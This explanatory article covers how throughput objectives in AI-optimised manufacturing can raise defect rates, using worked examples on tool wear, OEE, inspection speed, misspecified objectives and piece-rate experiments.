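# Speed and quality in AI-optimised manufacturing: how throughput goals cause defects and how to specify quality limits that hold

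## What factory optimisers decide and what they are told to maximise

A factory optimiser is software that chooses how a production line runs, such as how fast a machine turns, which order comes next, and whether a part moves on or goes to scrap. Engineers give it an objective, which is a quantity to maximise or minimise. That quantity is very often output per hour or a related measure such as cost per unit. Quality may be a second term in the objective, or it may be left to the inspection department. If the engineers handle quality badly, the software can meet its objective by making worse products or by letting more bad ones through.

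"AI" here covers very different systems. One adjusts potato dough in a Polish crisp factory, another writes fault reports about circuit boards, and the two can harm quality in different ways.

### Four kinds of system

A set-point optimiser chooses machine settings such as speed, feed or temperature. It takes in sensor readings from the line and measurements of the raw material. A model trained on past production predicts how a given combination of settings would affect the product, and the software searches for the combination with the best predicted result. The objective is usually output or yield, sometimes minus the cost of energy and scrap. Some optimisers send new settings straight to the machine, while others only recommend them to the operator.

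At the Pringles plant in Kutno, Poland, an AI model recommends adjustments and an operator decides whether to make them. According to BakeryandSnacks' *Can AI unlock your factory's hidden capacity?* (2026), sensors, lasers and cameras there capture around 200 data points every millisecond. A digital twin, which is a simulation updated with live data from the real line, predicts how the dough will behave. This is difficult because even potatoes from one supplier and region vary over the year. When the model detects an anomaly, it may recommend a change in water or oil. *Bigger crunch, smaller footprint* (2026), an account by the technology supplier, Siemens, also reports that the operator makes the final decision.

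Siemens reports 10% more capacity, 13% less waste and 7% better energy efficiency at Kutno. Elsewhere it attributes the capacity gain partly to more consistent dough and partly to faster filling and packaging. No independent assessment supports these figures, and BakeryandSnacks pointed out that producers have no baseline volumes or reject rates to compare with their own. Without the reject rates before and after, outsiders cannot tell what happened to defects as capacity rose.

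A scheduler decides which job runs on which machine and when, based on the order book, the due dates, and the state and queue of each machine. It normally can't change machine settings. Its objective is usually to maximise throughput, or to minimise lateness against due dates or the time a job spends in the factory. Many schedulers use a dispatching rule, which scores the waiting jobs whenever a machine becomes idle and starts the one with the highest score. Others use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Schedulers usually train in a simulated factory, and the reward might be the number of jobs finished per day.

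The gains on real data can be modest. Stöckermann (2025) trained dispatching systems for semiconductor factories and evaluated them on lateness and throughput, neither of which measures whether the chips work. On a real industrial dataset, the systems improved lateness by up to 4% and throughput by up to 1%. The gains were larger on simpler public test models.

A scheduler can affect quality without changing how any machine works, because machines of the same type differ in yield. *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning*, by Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion of the equipment maker Applied Materials, studies a rule with one parameter that controls whether a lot (a batch of wafers) may run now on a lower-yield machine or must wait for a chance at a better one. A factory might reset such a parameter once a week. The researchers used reinforcement learning to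 reset it far more often, to raise yield. If the same parameter were tuned for throughput alone, it would presumably send more lots to the lower-yield machines.

The closest example of a scheduler in use in 2026 comes from a shipyard. The World Economic Forum's *New Global Lighthouse Sites Demonstrate How AI Is Rewiring Manufacturing* (2026) reports that China Merchants Heavy Industry's yard at Haimen raised throughput 2.6-fold, cut dock time by 52% and improved first-pass assembly yield by 25%. The yard introduced AI-driven planning along with more than two dozen other digital tools, so the figures do not isolate what the planning contributed.

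Automated visual inspection uses camera images to sort products into good and bad. Engineers typically train it to match the labels people have given to a set of images. The factory then sets the threshold for rejecting a unit. A stricter threshold misses fewer defects but raises more false alarms. The system may reject a unit or stop the line, but it does not control how the unit is made.

NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reported in September that GE Appliances uses such cameras throughout its Roper plant in LaFayette, Georgia. If a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system shuts down that part of the line and plays loud music to summon staff. Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, told NPR that halting one assembly line can cost between $300 and $500 a minute. At that rate, a false alarm that stops a whole line for ten minutes has a visible, same-day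 cost of $3,000 to $5,000, while a wrong gasket that the camera misses costs nothing that day.

Language-model agents are the newest of the four. They are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. They can query databases, run simulations, write reports and, where the factory permits, send instructions to robots. Their objective is usually a written instruction, which leaves more room for interpretation than a formula does. It may come with a key performance indicator (KPI), the number a company uses to judge a line, a manager or an agent.

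The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a reference design for these agents, the Factory Operations Blueprint, which other firms adapt. In November, NVIDIA (2026) described an example on a circuit-board line. An alert from the optical inspection station triggers a second inspection, a robot carries the board to rework, and an agent looks for the cause and reports the evidence and a recommended fix. The developers define which decisions an operator must review. At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, agents built on the blueprint plan rush orders by running simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups. NVIDIA projects that this could cut costs by up to 20%. According to NVIDIA, Foxconn, one of the first manufacturers to adopt the design, expects an 80% improvement in the time it takes to find root causes and 15% higher labour productivity.

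Plants often run several of these systems at once. Rockwell Automation's factory in Singapore handles more than 1,000 products and over 20,000 changeovers a year. Rockwell Automation (2026) counts AI-driven quality control and predictive maintenance among more than 50 digital tools there, and *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026) describes an AI assistant that helps technicians with stalled machines. The World Economic Forum reports that units per person-hour rose by 43% while defects fell by 35%, so speed and quality may well improve together. However, the fall in defects could mean that the plant makes fewer bad units or that its inspectors find fewer, and the announcement does not specify which.

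### Counting output and defects

Suppose a line makes a batch of 1,000 circuit boards in two hours. Its throughput, the number of units it completes per hour, is 500. If 40 of the boards fail their specification, the defect rate is 4%, even if the defects go undetected.

Inspection catches 30 of the 40 defective boards, a detection rate of 75%. This example assumes that it rejects no good boards. The factory ships the other 970, including ten defective ones. These ten are escapes, meaning defective units that pass inspection and go to a customer or to the next stage of production. Good throughput counts only units that meet specification, so it is 960 boards in two hours, or 480 an hour.

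Six of the escapes might have a misplaced component that the camera should have caught, while the other four have a weak solder joint that conducts well in every factory test but cracks after eighteen months of heating and cooling. These four boards have latent defects, which appear only in use. They count among the 40 because the specification requires a working life of ten years, but even a flawless camera would have passed them.

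Lead time is the calendar time from raw material entering the factory to finished goods leaving it. If the parts for this batch arrived twelve days before the boards left, the lead time is 288 hours, and the line worked for two of them. The rest was mostly waiting. Running the line 10% faster would shorten the lead time by only about eleven minutes.

The factory sees only some of these numbers. It records 30 rejects, so its defect rate appears to be 3% and its good throughput 485. Correcting those figures requires finding out how many defects inspection missed. Published detection rates have the same problem, because a factory can only measure detection of defects that somebody there has identified by other means, which leaves out latent ones. NVIDIA, for example, reports that a system the software firm Spingence is developing for Cooler Master, a maker of computer parts, achieves 99.6% "defect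 recall" (the machine-learning term for detection rate) and cuts escapes by 78%.

### Objectives, weights and limits

An engineer who wants an optimiser to account for defects as well as speed can put both into the objective, but must then choose a weight, which sets how much one goal counts against the other. Suppose the objective adds one point for every good board and subtracts five for every defective one. In two hours the line can make the batch above, with 960 good boards and 40 defective, or run faster and make 1,040 good and 60 defective. The slower setting scores 760 and the faster one 740, so the optimiser chooses the slower. If the weight is three points instead of five, the same two settings score 840 and 860, and the optimiser chooses the faster.

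A quality limit, by contrast, is a condition that a solution must meet regardless of how much output is lost. In optimisation this is usually called a constraint. A 5% limit on the defect rate rules out the faster setting, however much a good board is worth, because 60 bad boards in 1,100 is about 5.5%.

### Overall equipment effectiveness

Many plants rate a line by one score, overall equipment effectiveness (OEE), which is the product of three fractions. Availability is the share of planned time that the line ran, performance is the actual speed as a share of the ideal speed, and quality is the share of units that came out good. The World Economic Forum credits a pharmaceutical factory of China's Taiji Group with a 13% increase in OEE but does not break the increase down into the three fractions.

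The breakdown matters, because a gain in one term can hide a loss in another. Take an eight-hour shift on a line with an ideal speed of ten units a minute, run once at a moderate pace and once faster:

| | Moderate pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, of 480 planned minutes | 432 | 432 |
| Availability | 90% | 90% |
| Units per minute | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Performance | 80% | 95% |
| Units made | 3,456 | 4,104 |
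| Defective units | 69 | 246 |
| Quality | 98% | 94% |
| OEE | 70.6% | 80.4% |

The score rises by almost ten points while the number of defective units more than triples. The product of the three fractions is the number of good units as a percentage of what the line could have made at ideal speed in the planned time, here 4,800, so OEE measures good throughput. A defective unit lowers the score only because it isn't counted as good. The score leaves out the cost of scrapping it and the effect on a customer who receives it. On these numbers, the faster line would keep its higher score until the quality term fell to about 82.5%, with more than 700 defective units in the shift.

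The quality term also usually comes from inspection records, which count a defective unit as good if inspection misses it. If inspection caught 75% of defective units, the faster shift would record a quality of about 95.5% instead of 94%, and an OEE of nearly 82%. OEE can still be a good measure of how fully a plant uses its machines, but it doesn't measure what reaches the customer. An optimiser set to maximise OEE can raise its score by speeding up as long as good output keeps growing.

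### When the evidence arrives

A sensor at the end of the line counts a finished unit within seconds. Inspection finds some defects within seconds or hours. The defects it misses don't show up until somebody uses the product.

GE Appliances has tools at both ends of this range. The company and Google announced on 22 April that more than 800 AI agents were in use in its factories and supply chain (Okafor, 2026, *GE Appliances Puts 800 AI Agents to Work in Its Factories*). Agents there analyse the data from a shift in minutes, according to Assembly Magazine. Another tool searches customer feedback for patterns of visible defects, so it cannot start until a customer has received the product and complained.

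An optimiser that adjusts the line every ten minutes, day and night, makes 4,320 adjustments in thirty days. If the first complaint about a misplaced component takes thirty days to come back, all of those adjustments are based on output counts and the factory's own inspection. The weak solder joints take even longer to fail. At 500 boards an hour around the clock, the line will have made more than six million further boards before the first joint cracks.

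## Measuring how defects rise with speed

Running a line faster usually raises its defect rate, but the size of the increase depends on the process and on how fast the line already runs. An optimiser that chooses speeds therefore needs a curve that gives the defect rate at every speed it may choose. The physical causes of defects suggest the shape of this curve, but its values have to be measured in trials on the line itself.

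### Cutting, moulding and screwdriving

A metal-cutting tool wears as it works, and a worn tool leaves a rougher surface and less accurate dimensions. Faster cutting heats the edge and wears it out sooner. The American engineer Frederick Taylor described the effect in 1907 with an equation that machinists still use:

V × T^n = C

Here V is the cutting speed and T is the tool life, the number of minutes a tool lasts at that speed. Engineers find the constants n and C by experiment for a given tool, metal and depth of cut. The smaller n is, the more an increase in speed shortens tool life.

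Digges tested the equation on nickel-steel forgings in *Cutting Tests with Cemented Tungsten Carbide Lathe Tools* (US Bureau of Standards, 1930). Tools lasted an average of 155.9 minutes at 90 feet a minute and 9.0 minutes at 160. The results fitted an n of 1/5 and a C of 255, so tool life is (255/V)^5 minutes, or about 108 minutes at 100 feet a minute and 43 minutes at 120. A faster tool also cuts more metal each minute, so the number of parts it can finish falls with the fourth power of speed, not the fifth. Since 1.2^4 is about 2.07, a tool running 20% faster finishes roughly half as many parts.

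Suppose a tool can make 100 good parts at the slower speed, and the shop changes it after 90. At the faster speed it wears out after about 48 parts, so unless somebody notices, a worn tool cuts the last 42 of every 90. An optimiser that controls speed but not the tool-change schedule could cause this with a single adjustment. Some tools will also fail well before the average tool life. In one set of Digges's tests, seven tools run under the same conditions lasted from 11.5 to 30.6 minutes.

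Slower cutting isn't always better. According to Industrial Press' *Machinery's Handbook* (2020), Taylor's equation fits only the faster side of the real curve of tool life against cutting speed. Below a certain speed, tool life gets shorter again and the surface finish is poor.

In injection moulding, a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, waits for it to cool and ejects the part. Cutting the cooling time can produce more parts an hour, but the mould holds the part in shape while it hardens. PlasticsToday's *The Troubleshooter* (2024) warns that parts ejected too early shrink more, can warp, and can stick in the wrong half of the mould. Some of the shrinkage happens after ejection, so a part measured while still warm may pass and later turn out too short. The column also lists defects caused by injecting the plastic too slowly, and says faster cycles generally make a process more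 consistent, up to a point. These are a practitioner's rules, and the column gives no defect rates.

In Assembly Magazine's *Fast Driving Threatens Bolt Life*, an engineer describes a General Motors electronics plant that tried to raise throughput by replacing its 1,100 rpm screwdrivers with models running at 1,800 to 2,600 rpm. Complaints of stripped, broken, missing and unseated screws followed. Another GM plant had made the same change and then switched to a 700 rpm electric driver. Its fastener defects returned to single digits per million, and its total output rose because it had fewer units to repair or scrap. Some of the improvement may have come from the switch from air-powered to electric drivers rather than from the lower speed.

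Friction causes much of the trouble. A power driver commonly stops when it reaches a set torque. By a rule of thumb in the same article, friction under the screw head uses up about 50% of that torque and friction in the thread another 40%, leaving about 10% to clamp the parts together. With those shares, if the coefficient of friction falls by 20%, the same torque produces about 22% more clamping force, and if it rises by 20%, about 15% less. Too much force can stretch the screw or strip the thread, while too little may let the joint work loose.

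*Effect of Tightening Speed on Thread and Under-Head Coefficient of Friction* (2007) reports that tightening speed strongly affects friction and, through it, clamping force. Sources disagree about the direction of the effect: the GM engineer associates high speed with more friction, whereas Fastener World (2021) states that speed reduces friction until the surfaces meet. The direction may well depend on the materials and the lubricant. In either case the driver still reaches its set torque, so a weak joint passes the torque check and becomes a latent defect.

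Only part of the operation may need to be slow. According to a separate Assembly Magazine article on tightening, the run-down, the stage before the screw begins to clamp, can be done at maximum speed if the screw turns freely. An optimiser with one speed setting for the whole operation can't speed up the run-down alone.

### Less time to inspect each unit

A faster line leaves less time to inspect each unit, so more defective units can reach customers even if the line makes no more of them. *Utilizing Deep Learning for Defect Inspection in Hand Tool Assembly* describes a camera system that checks wrenches on a conveyor belt. At 22 wrenches a minute, the system detected about 83% of defects, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. At 78 a minute, it detected 76–77% of defects and the false-alarm rate rose to 18%, probably because the images blurred. The share of defects it missed therefore rose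 from about 17% to 23–24%, so at least a third more would get through from the same number of defects.

The samples were small. Two belt settings produced the same actual speed but had detection rates of 77.1% and 76.0%, so a difference of one percentage point means little here. The overall decline is several times larger.

Lin, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Vision-Based Automated Inspection of Box Meals for Food Portion Defects*, put a plastic cockroach into boxed meals and ran them past a camera. Their software divides each image into small squares and classifies each one. As the belt sped up from 23 boxes a minute to 82, the share of cockroach squares that the software recognised fell from 67% to 56%. It still caught every contaminated box, but it also rejected 20% of the good boxes at the highest speed, compared with none at the two lower speeds. A factory that tracked only the contaminated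 boxes would have seen no harm from the higher speed. Lin and colleagues call these results preliminary and want much larger trials at each speed.

There is less evidence on how speed affects human inspectors. PlasticsToday advises giving operators enough time to examine parts. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection* studied people checking aircraft engine blades at their own pace, and only suggests that less time might lower their accuracy.

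### Defects that continue until someone notices

The damage from a fault also depends on how long it lasts. Kim and Gershwin, in *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line*, distinguish two extreme kinds of quality failure. In a random failure, each part has the same chance of being bad regardless of the part before it, for instance because of flaws in the raw material. In a persistent failure, the machine itself changes, such as when a tool breaks, and every part is bad until somebody repairs it. Stopping the machine quickly is the best policy for both quality and output after a persistent failure, but after a random one it reduces output without preventing further defects.

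Kim (2005), in *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, models persistent failures with a machine that is always in one of three states. It is making good parts, making bad parts without anyone knowing, or standing still for repair. It passes from good to bad at a rate g, which is one divided by the average time between quality failures. It leaves the bad state at a rate f, which is one divided by the average time to detect the problem, plus the rate of ordinary breakdowns. The share of parts that are good is then

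yield = f / (f + g)

Suppose a tool fails every ten hours on average, people take half an hour to notice, and ordinary breakdowns are rare enough to ignore. Then g is 0.1 an hour, f is 2 an hour and the yield is 95.2%. If people take two hours to notice, f is 0.5 an hour and the yield drops to 83.3%, although the machine fails no more often. Kim concludes that a machine with persistent failures has no inherent yield, because its yield depends heavily on how soon somebody detects the bad parts and stops the machine.

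By Taylor's equation, if the tools behave like Digges's, running 20% faster makes them fail about 2.5 times as often. With the same half-hour delay, the defect rate would rise from 4.8% to 11.1%.

In some factories, the delay in catching a worn tool is closer to a fixed number of parts than a fixed time, for example where an inspector checks every fiftieth part. Each worn tool then produces about the same number of bad parts at any speed. The defect rate depends on how many tools fail per thousand parts, and with Digges's tools it rises with roughly the fourth power of speed while the defect rate is low.

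### Where good output peaks

If defects rise this steeply, a faster line can eventually make fewer good units. In *Effects of operating speed on production quality and throughput*, Owen and Blumenfeld (2008) derive a representative relationship between quality and speed, and use it to model how scrap, repair and rework affect a system's throughput. They find that when quality deteriorates with speed, a faster system does not necessarily produce more, contrary to the general assumption that throughput increases with operating speed.

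The effect is easiest to see on an invented line that scraps every defective unit it finds. The line runs at v units an hour, up to a maximum of 300, and its defect rate p follows the fourth-power pattern:

p = 0.005 × (v/100)^4

Its good output is v(1 − p) units an hour. The last column of the table assumes that inspection catches 90% of defective units and rejects no good ones.

| Units made per hour | Defect rate | Defective units per hour | Good units per hour | Defective share of shipped units |
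|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.05% |
| 150 | 2.5% | 3.8 | 146 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 16 | 184 | 0.9% |
| 251 | 20% | 50 | 201 | 2.4% |
| 300 | 40.5% | 121.5 | 179 | 6.4% |

Good output peaks at about 251 units an hour. The number of defective units made per hour, vp, grows with the fifth power of speed, so making one more unit an hour adds 5p defective units an hour. When the defect rate p reaches 20%, where (v/100)^4 equals 40, each additional unit made an hour adds one defective unit an hour, so good output stops rising. Above that speed good output falls, and at full speed the line makes fewer good units than at 200 an hour.

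Increasing speed from 200 to 251 units an hour, the last stretch before the peak, adds about 17 good units and 34 defective ones an hour. The customer receives about five defective units an hour instead of 1.6, assuming that inspection works equally well at both speeds. If the detection rate fell to 80% at the higher speed, about 4.8% of shipped units would be defective, twice the figure in the table.

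Repairs can make output peak at a much lower speed. Suppose the factory catches and repairs every defective unit, and each repair stops the line for two minutes. Finished output then peaks when the line runs at about 172 units an hour between stoppages, and averages about 138 an hour once repair time is counted. At a running speed of 251, it would average only about 94, because the line would be stopped most of the time. This is one way a plant can gain output by slowing down, as the GM plant did with its screwdrivers.

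### Why faster factories often have better quality

Much research on factories seems to point the other way. Advocates of just-in-time production, in which each stage makes things only as the next one needs them, have long held that the fastest factories also tend to have the best quality. Roger Schmenner made this case in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Merit of Making Things Fast*, which measures speed by lead time, or what Schmenner calls throughput time. In one of the article's examples, a European car-parts maker cut its lead time from twelve weeks to three. It moved production to one site, rearranged the layout and halved its inventories, and became profitable again without selling more.

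Schmenner hypothesises that shortening lead time does more for a factory's productivity than anything else. It forces managers to reduce stocks, set-up times and batch sizes, and it encourages better quality. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review summary, Schmenner's article rests on three research studies, in which only the just-in-time techniques had a statistically demonstrable effect on productivity.

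Krupka argues in *Time as a Primary System Metric* that a firm that manages time properly will also get cost and quality under control. To make lead times short and predictable, a factory must remove the causes of delay, including rework, breakdowns, missing materials, inaccurate parts lists and gaps in operators' skills. Several of these also cause defects.

Short inspection queues matter even more when a failure persists until someone notices it. Suppose 400 parts are waiting between a machine and the station that inspects them. When a tool breaks, the first bad part joins the back of the queue, and by the time an inspector sees it, the machine has made about 400 more. With a queue of 50, it would have made about 50. The shorter queue prevents about 350 defects per broken tool without slowing the machine.

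Reducing the stock between two machines helps only up to a point, because stock also keeps the second machine busy while the first is under repair. Kim and Gershwin, in *Integrated quality and quantity modeling of a production line*, studied a line in which the first machine had quality failures and parts were inspected only at the second. A larger stock between the machines reduced the output of good parts in some cases and increased it in others.

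Good quality may also partly explain short lead times, since a factory with fewer defects does less rework and so finishes orders sooner. Well-managed factories may also be better at both. The mechanism is still plausible, and I see no conflict between it and the curve above, because the two concern different kinds of speed.

Lead time is mostly waiting. The batch of circuit boards in the earlier example spent 286 hours waiting, and halving that would save 143 hours without changing how anyone makes a board. Schmenner's own illustrations also save time by cutting waiting. In one, reported by the Kelley School of Business, an operation fell from more than two hours to 45 minutes because a well-rehearsed team did each useful step with no idle time in between. Hopp and Spearman's *To Pull or Not to Pull* defines "pull" production, a central idea of just-in-time, as a way of limiting unfinished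 work in the factory, which doesn't require any machine to run faster.

Schmenner's later work discourages keeping machines busy for its own sake. In a 1998 paper quoted in *Leveraging Strategic Demand Variability* (2025), he and Morgan Swink recommend that factories stop using machine utilisation as a performance measure and track lead time and variability instead.

An optimiser told to minimise lead time may speed up the machines, because that also shortens queues. Suppose 80 units an hour arrive at random at a machine that can process 100 an hour, with processing times that also vary randomly. In the standard queueing model, a unit spends three minutes there on average, most of it waiting. Raising the machine's speed to 110 an hour cuts this to two minutes, but it also raises the defect rate by 46% if that rate grows with the fourth power of speed. Halving the variance of both the times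 between arrivals and the processing times would cut the average to about 1.8 minutes at the original speed. The just-in-time evidence supports reducing variance but offers little support for raising speed, although both would improve measured lead times.

### Running trials on a real line

To find the curve for a real line, engineers have to set the speed deliberately and count the resulting defects. Quality Magazine advises experimenters to decide what to measure and how, then sort the influences on the process into those they will vary, those they will hold fixed and those they will leave uncontrolled as noise. In a speed trial, engineers might vary the speed, keep the tool-change schedule fixed and let the raw material differ between batches as usual. The trial should cover the whole range of speeds the optimiser can choose.

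The order of the runs matters because the metal can vary between them. Digges tested one tool at each setting, then a second at each, and so on, so that differences in the metal would affect all the settings about equally. At 160 feet a minute, with the same feed and depth of cut, tools lasted 9.0 minutes on average on one pair of forgings and 22.5 minutes on another forging of the same type of steel. By Taylor's equation, slowing the lathe by about a sixth would have lengthened tool life by as much. If all the slow runs had used one forging and all the fast runs another, nobody could have separated the effect of speed from that of the metal.

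Low defect rates take a long time to measure. The typical error in a measured defect rate, as a fraction of that rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of defects found, so 25 defects give an error of about 20%. On the invented line, finding 25 defects takes about an hour and a half at 200 units an hour, but 50 hours and 5,000 units at 100 an hour. Each run must also last long enough for tools to wear and machines to heat up, because an hour at high speed with a fresh tool may produce no extra defects.

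The line's own inspection isn't reliable enough to count defects in a trial, because its detection rate may fall as speed rises. If detection dropped from 83% to 76%, roughly as it did for the wrenches, the true defect rate could rise by 9% without the recorded rate changing. Engineers should have the trial units inspected again slowly, including those that passed, and put a sample through stress or lifetime tests to look for latent defects.

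According to another Assembly Magazine article, factories often begin a fastening operation without investigating driver speed and related factors. When the GM engineers finally tested different speeds by driving more than 500 screws into test pieces of ABS plastic, they found that 500 rpm worked best. That was less than half the speed of the drivers the plant had used before the trouble started.

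Factories already have large amounts of past production data, but a model fitted to it can be badly wrong at speeds they have not tried, so trials are still needed. Suppose the invented production line has always run at between 95 and 105 units an hour. Its defect rate rises from about 0.41% to 0.61% over that range, and reliably detecting even this difference would take some 20,000 units at each end. A straight line would fit the data almost perfectly. Extended to 300 units an hour, it predicts a defect rate of about 4.5% and 286 good units an hour, so an optimiser using it would choose full speed. The true figures are 40.5% and 179. More data from the same range would make the straight line more precise but would not show that defects rise much faster at higher speeds.

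A curved model would do better only if its builders already knew the right curve. Digges cautioned against using short tests to predict very long tool lives, even with an equation that fitted the tests well. A shop that had always cut metal at speeds below the peak in the *Machinery's Handbook* curve would have records showing that tools last longer at higher speeds.

Past data can also mislead because operators tend to slow a line down when the material is difficult or defects start to appear, and speed it up when everything is going well. The records may then show more defects at low speeds than at high ones, and a model trained on them would recommend speeding up to improve quality.

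## Finding what the objective leaves out

An optimiser with an accurate curve of defects against speed can still make bad products, because it responds only to the defects included in its objective. Suppose a machine moulds plastic covers. Injecting and ejecting each cover takes 20 seconds, and the optimiser sets a further cooling time of 4 to 20 seconds. Its objective is the number of covers per hour that pass a size check while still warm.

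In this invented example, 0.1% of covers cooled for 20 seconds warp after the check, and the share doubles with every two seconds cut from the cooling time. A good cover is worth $1 to the company and a warped one costs it $5.

| Cooling time (seconds) | Covers passed per hour | Share that warp later | Value to the company per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 0.1% | $89 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.4% | $98 |
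| 12 | 112.5 | 1.6% | $102 |
| 10 | 120 | 3.2% | $97 |
| 8 | 129 | 6.4% | $79 |
| 4 | 150 | 25.6% | −$80 |

Every cut in cooling time raises the objective. The first few cuts also help the company, but cuts below about 12 seconds lose it money. An operator who trims two seconds a week and stops after four weeks leaves the company $13 an hour better off. Software that searches the whole range sets the cooling time to four seconds, and the company loses $80 an hour. Both have the same objective, and the software does more damage because it is better at maximising that objective.

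The range of settings the software can choose from matters as much as its objective. If the machine could not open the mould before ten seconds, the same software would choose ten seconds and leave the company better off than it was at the start.

### Why omitted qualities fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, which for a factory might be output, strength and durability, and always prefers more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so only some combinations are possible. The person can write only some of the attributes into the objective, and the optimiser improves it as far as it can.

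If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not yet have settled. In the moulding example, the limited resource is time, and the omitted attribute is the shape of the cover after it has cooled completely.

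An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, as the ten-second case shows. A second theorem gives two conditions under which it is. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the state of the world either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when increasing any attribute makes it less valuable relative to the resources it takes up. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for full optimisation to end below a given level of value. When the first condition holds, there is such a minimum for any level, however bad.

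Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only two of them into the objective. Whichever two the designer picks, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A factory that tests an optimiser briefly may see only the rise. A trial of the moulding software that stopped at 14 seconds would show 18% more output and a real gain for the company.

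### Whether a factory meets the assumptions

The assumption of limited resources holds where speed and quality compete for the same thing, such as cooling time in moulding or tool life in cutting. It fails, for example, at very low cutting speeds, where cutting faster gives parts a better surface. Many factories can also raise output for a while without losing any quality by removing waste such as long queues and idle machines.

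The waste gives limited protection, though, because an optimiser whose objective omits quality won't necessarily remove waste before it cuts cooling time. It takes whichever step raises output more, and if the two raise it equally, it may take either.

The assumption of full optimisation doesn't hold in most factories. Machines have speed limits, operators reject recommendations, and engineers revise objectives when something goes wrong. At the Pringles plant, an operator decides whether to make each adjustment the model recommends. But an optimiser can do harm before it reaches the theoretical extreme. Once the moulding software cools the covers for less than about nine seconds, which is well within its range, the company is worse off than it was at the start.

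The worst case depends on the product. A defective crisp is stale or broken, but a defective brake part can kill someone, and making more brake parts doesn't make up for a death. The theorem's alarming conclusion therefore applies best to products whose hidden defects are dangerous, and to optimisers that can vary settings widely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. An engineer could approximate this by fixing the cooling time at 20 seconds and letting the software adjust only settings that cannot affect warping. The company would give up the extra $13 an hour it could get by cooling for 12 seconds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown, which is the harder problem.

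The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This works in the model if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. It also requires the person revising the objective to see the full state of the world each time, including whatever the objective omits. An engineer cannot do this when defects are latent. If covers take a month to warp, an engineer who reviews the objective every week sees covers that still look good.

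### Paying workers for quantity

Economists studied the same problem in workers long before factories used optimisers of this kind. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employee who divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure. One example is a production worker responsible for volume and quality. If volume is easy to measure and quality is not, a piece rate (payment for each unit made) may lead the worker to make more units of lower quality.

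The best piece rate depends on how strongly the two tasks compete. Suppose the employer cannot measure quality at all, and the worker does not mind a variable income. Provided the worker still puts some effort into both tasks, the best piece rate is

a = B1 − B2 × (C12/C22)

Here B1 is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on quantity, and B2 is the same for quality. The ratio C12/C22 comes from the worker's cost of effort, and is how much quality effort the worker drops for each unit of effort added to quantity.

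Suppose an extra unit of effort on quantity is worth $10 to the employer and displaces half a unit of effort on quality. If a unit of quality effort is worth $8, the employer loses $4 of quality for every $10 of quantity, and the best piece rate is $6. If a unit of quality effort is worth $20, the loss cancels the gain and the best piece rate is zero. When the best rate is positive, a worker's dislike of risk lowers it further, because piece-rate pay makes the worker's income depend on luck.

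Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even when the worker is indifferent to risk. They imagine a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and will divide it as the customer asks. Any bonus for punctuality moves all of that effort to punctuality, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. With a fixed wage, the customer gets some punctuality and some attention to detail.

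This result depends on assuming that an hour of effort is equally tiring on any task. Otherwise a small bonus would move only some of the effort. The direction of the effect holds more generally, and Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing and often come with careful checks on quality.

### Experiments with piece rates

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarm devices and GPS accessories at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories recorded how many units each worker made, but they inspected no more than 5% of the products and did not record who had made the ones they inspected. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit and trace each defect to a worker.

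After a period of normal work, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for output and another without it. Half had the bonus first. The bonus paid a fixed sum for every unit above an hourly target and came to roughly 40% of base pay. The target was on average 24% higher than normal output. In the round without the bonus, workers received a letter encouraging them to work hard.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the letter alone, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it raised the defect rate by 72.4%. Because one unit can contain several errors, they measured the defect rate as a share of all the errors a worker could have made.

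The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. About a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate before taking logarithms. They report that changing this number does not alter the results, but the method still gives great weight to hours in which a worker went from no defects to a few. The simple averages show a smaller increase, from 1.2% with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because output also rose, the two estimates imply roughly one and a half to two times as many defects an hour.

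Output rose even after the researchers subtracted defective units. An employer who counted only good units would have judged the bonus a success, much as the faster shift in the earlier example scored higher on overall equipment effectiveness. Whether it was a success depends on how much harm a defective clock or alarm does to the people who receive it.

The results depended on how the workers were usually paid. Among those on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the estimated defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again find a statistically significant trade-off only for the flat-wage group. They suggest that the piece-rate workers were already working close to their limits. Piece rates may have lowered quality when the factories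 first introduced them, so these results don't show that piece rates are safe for quality.

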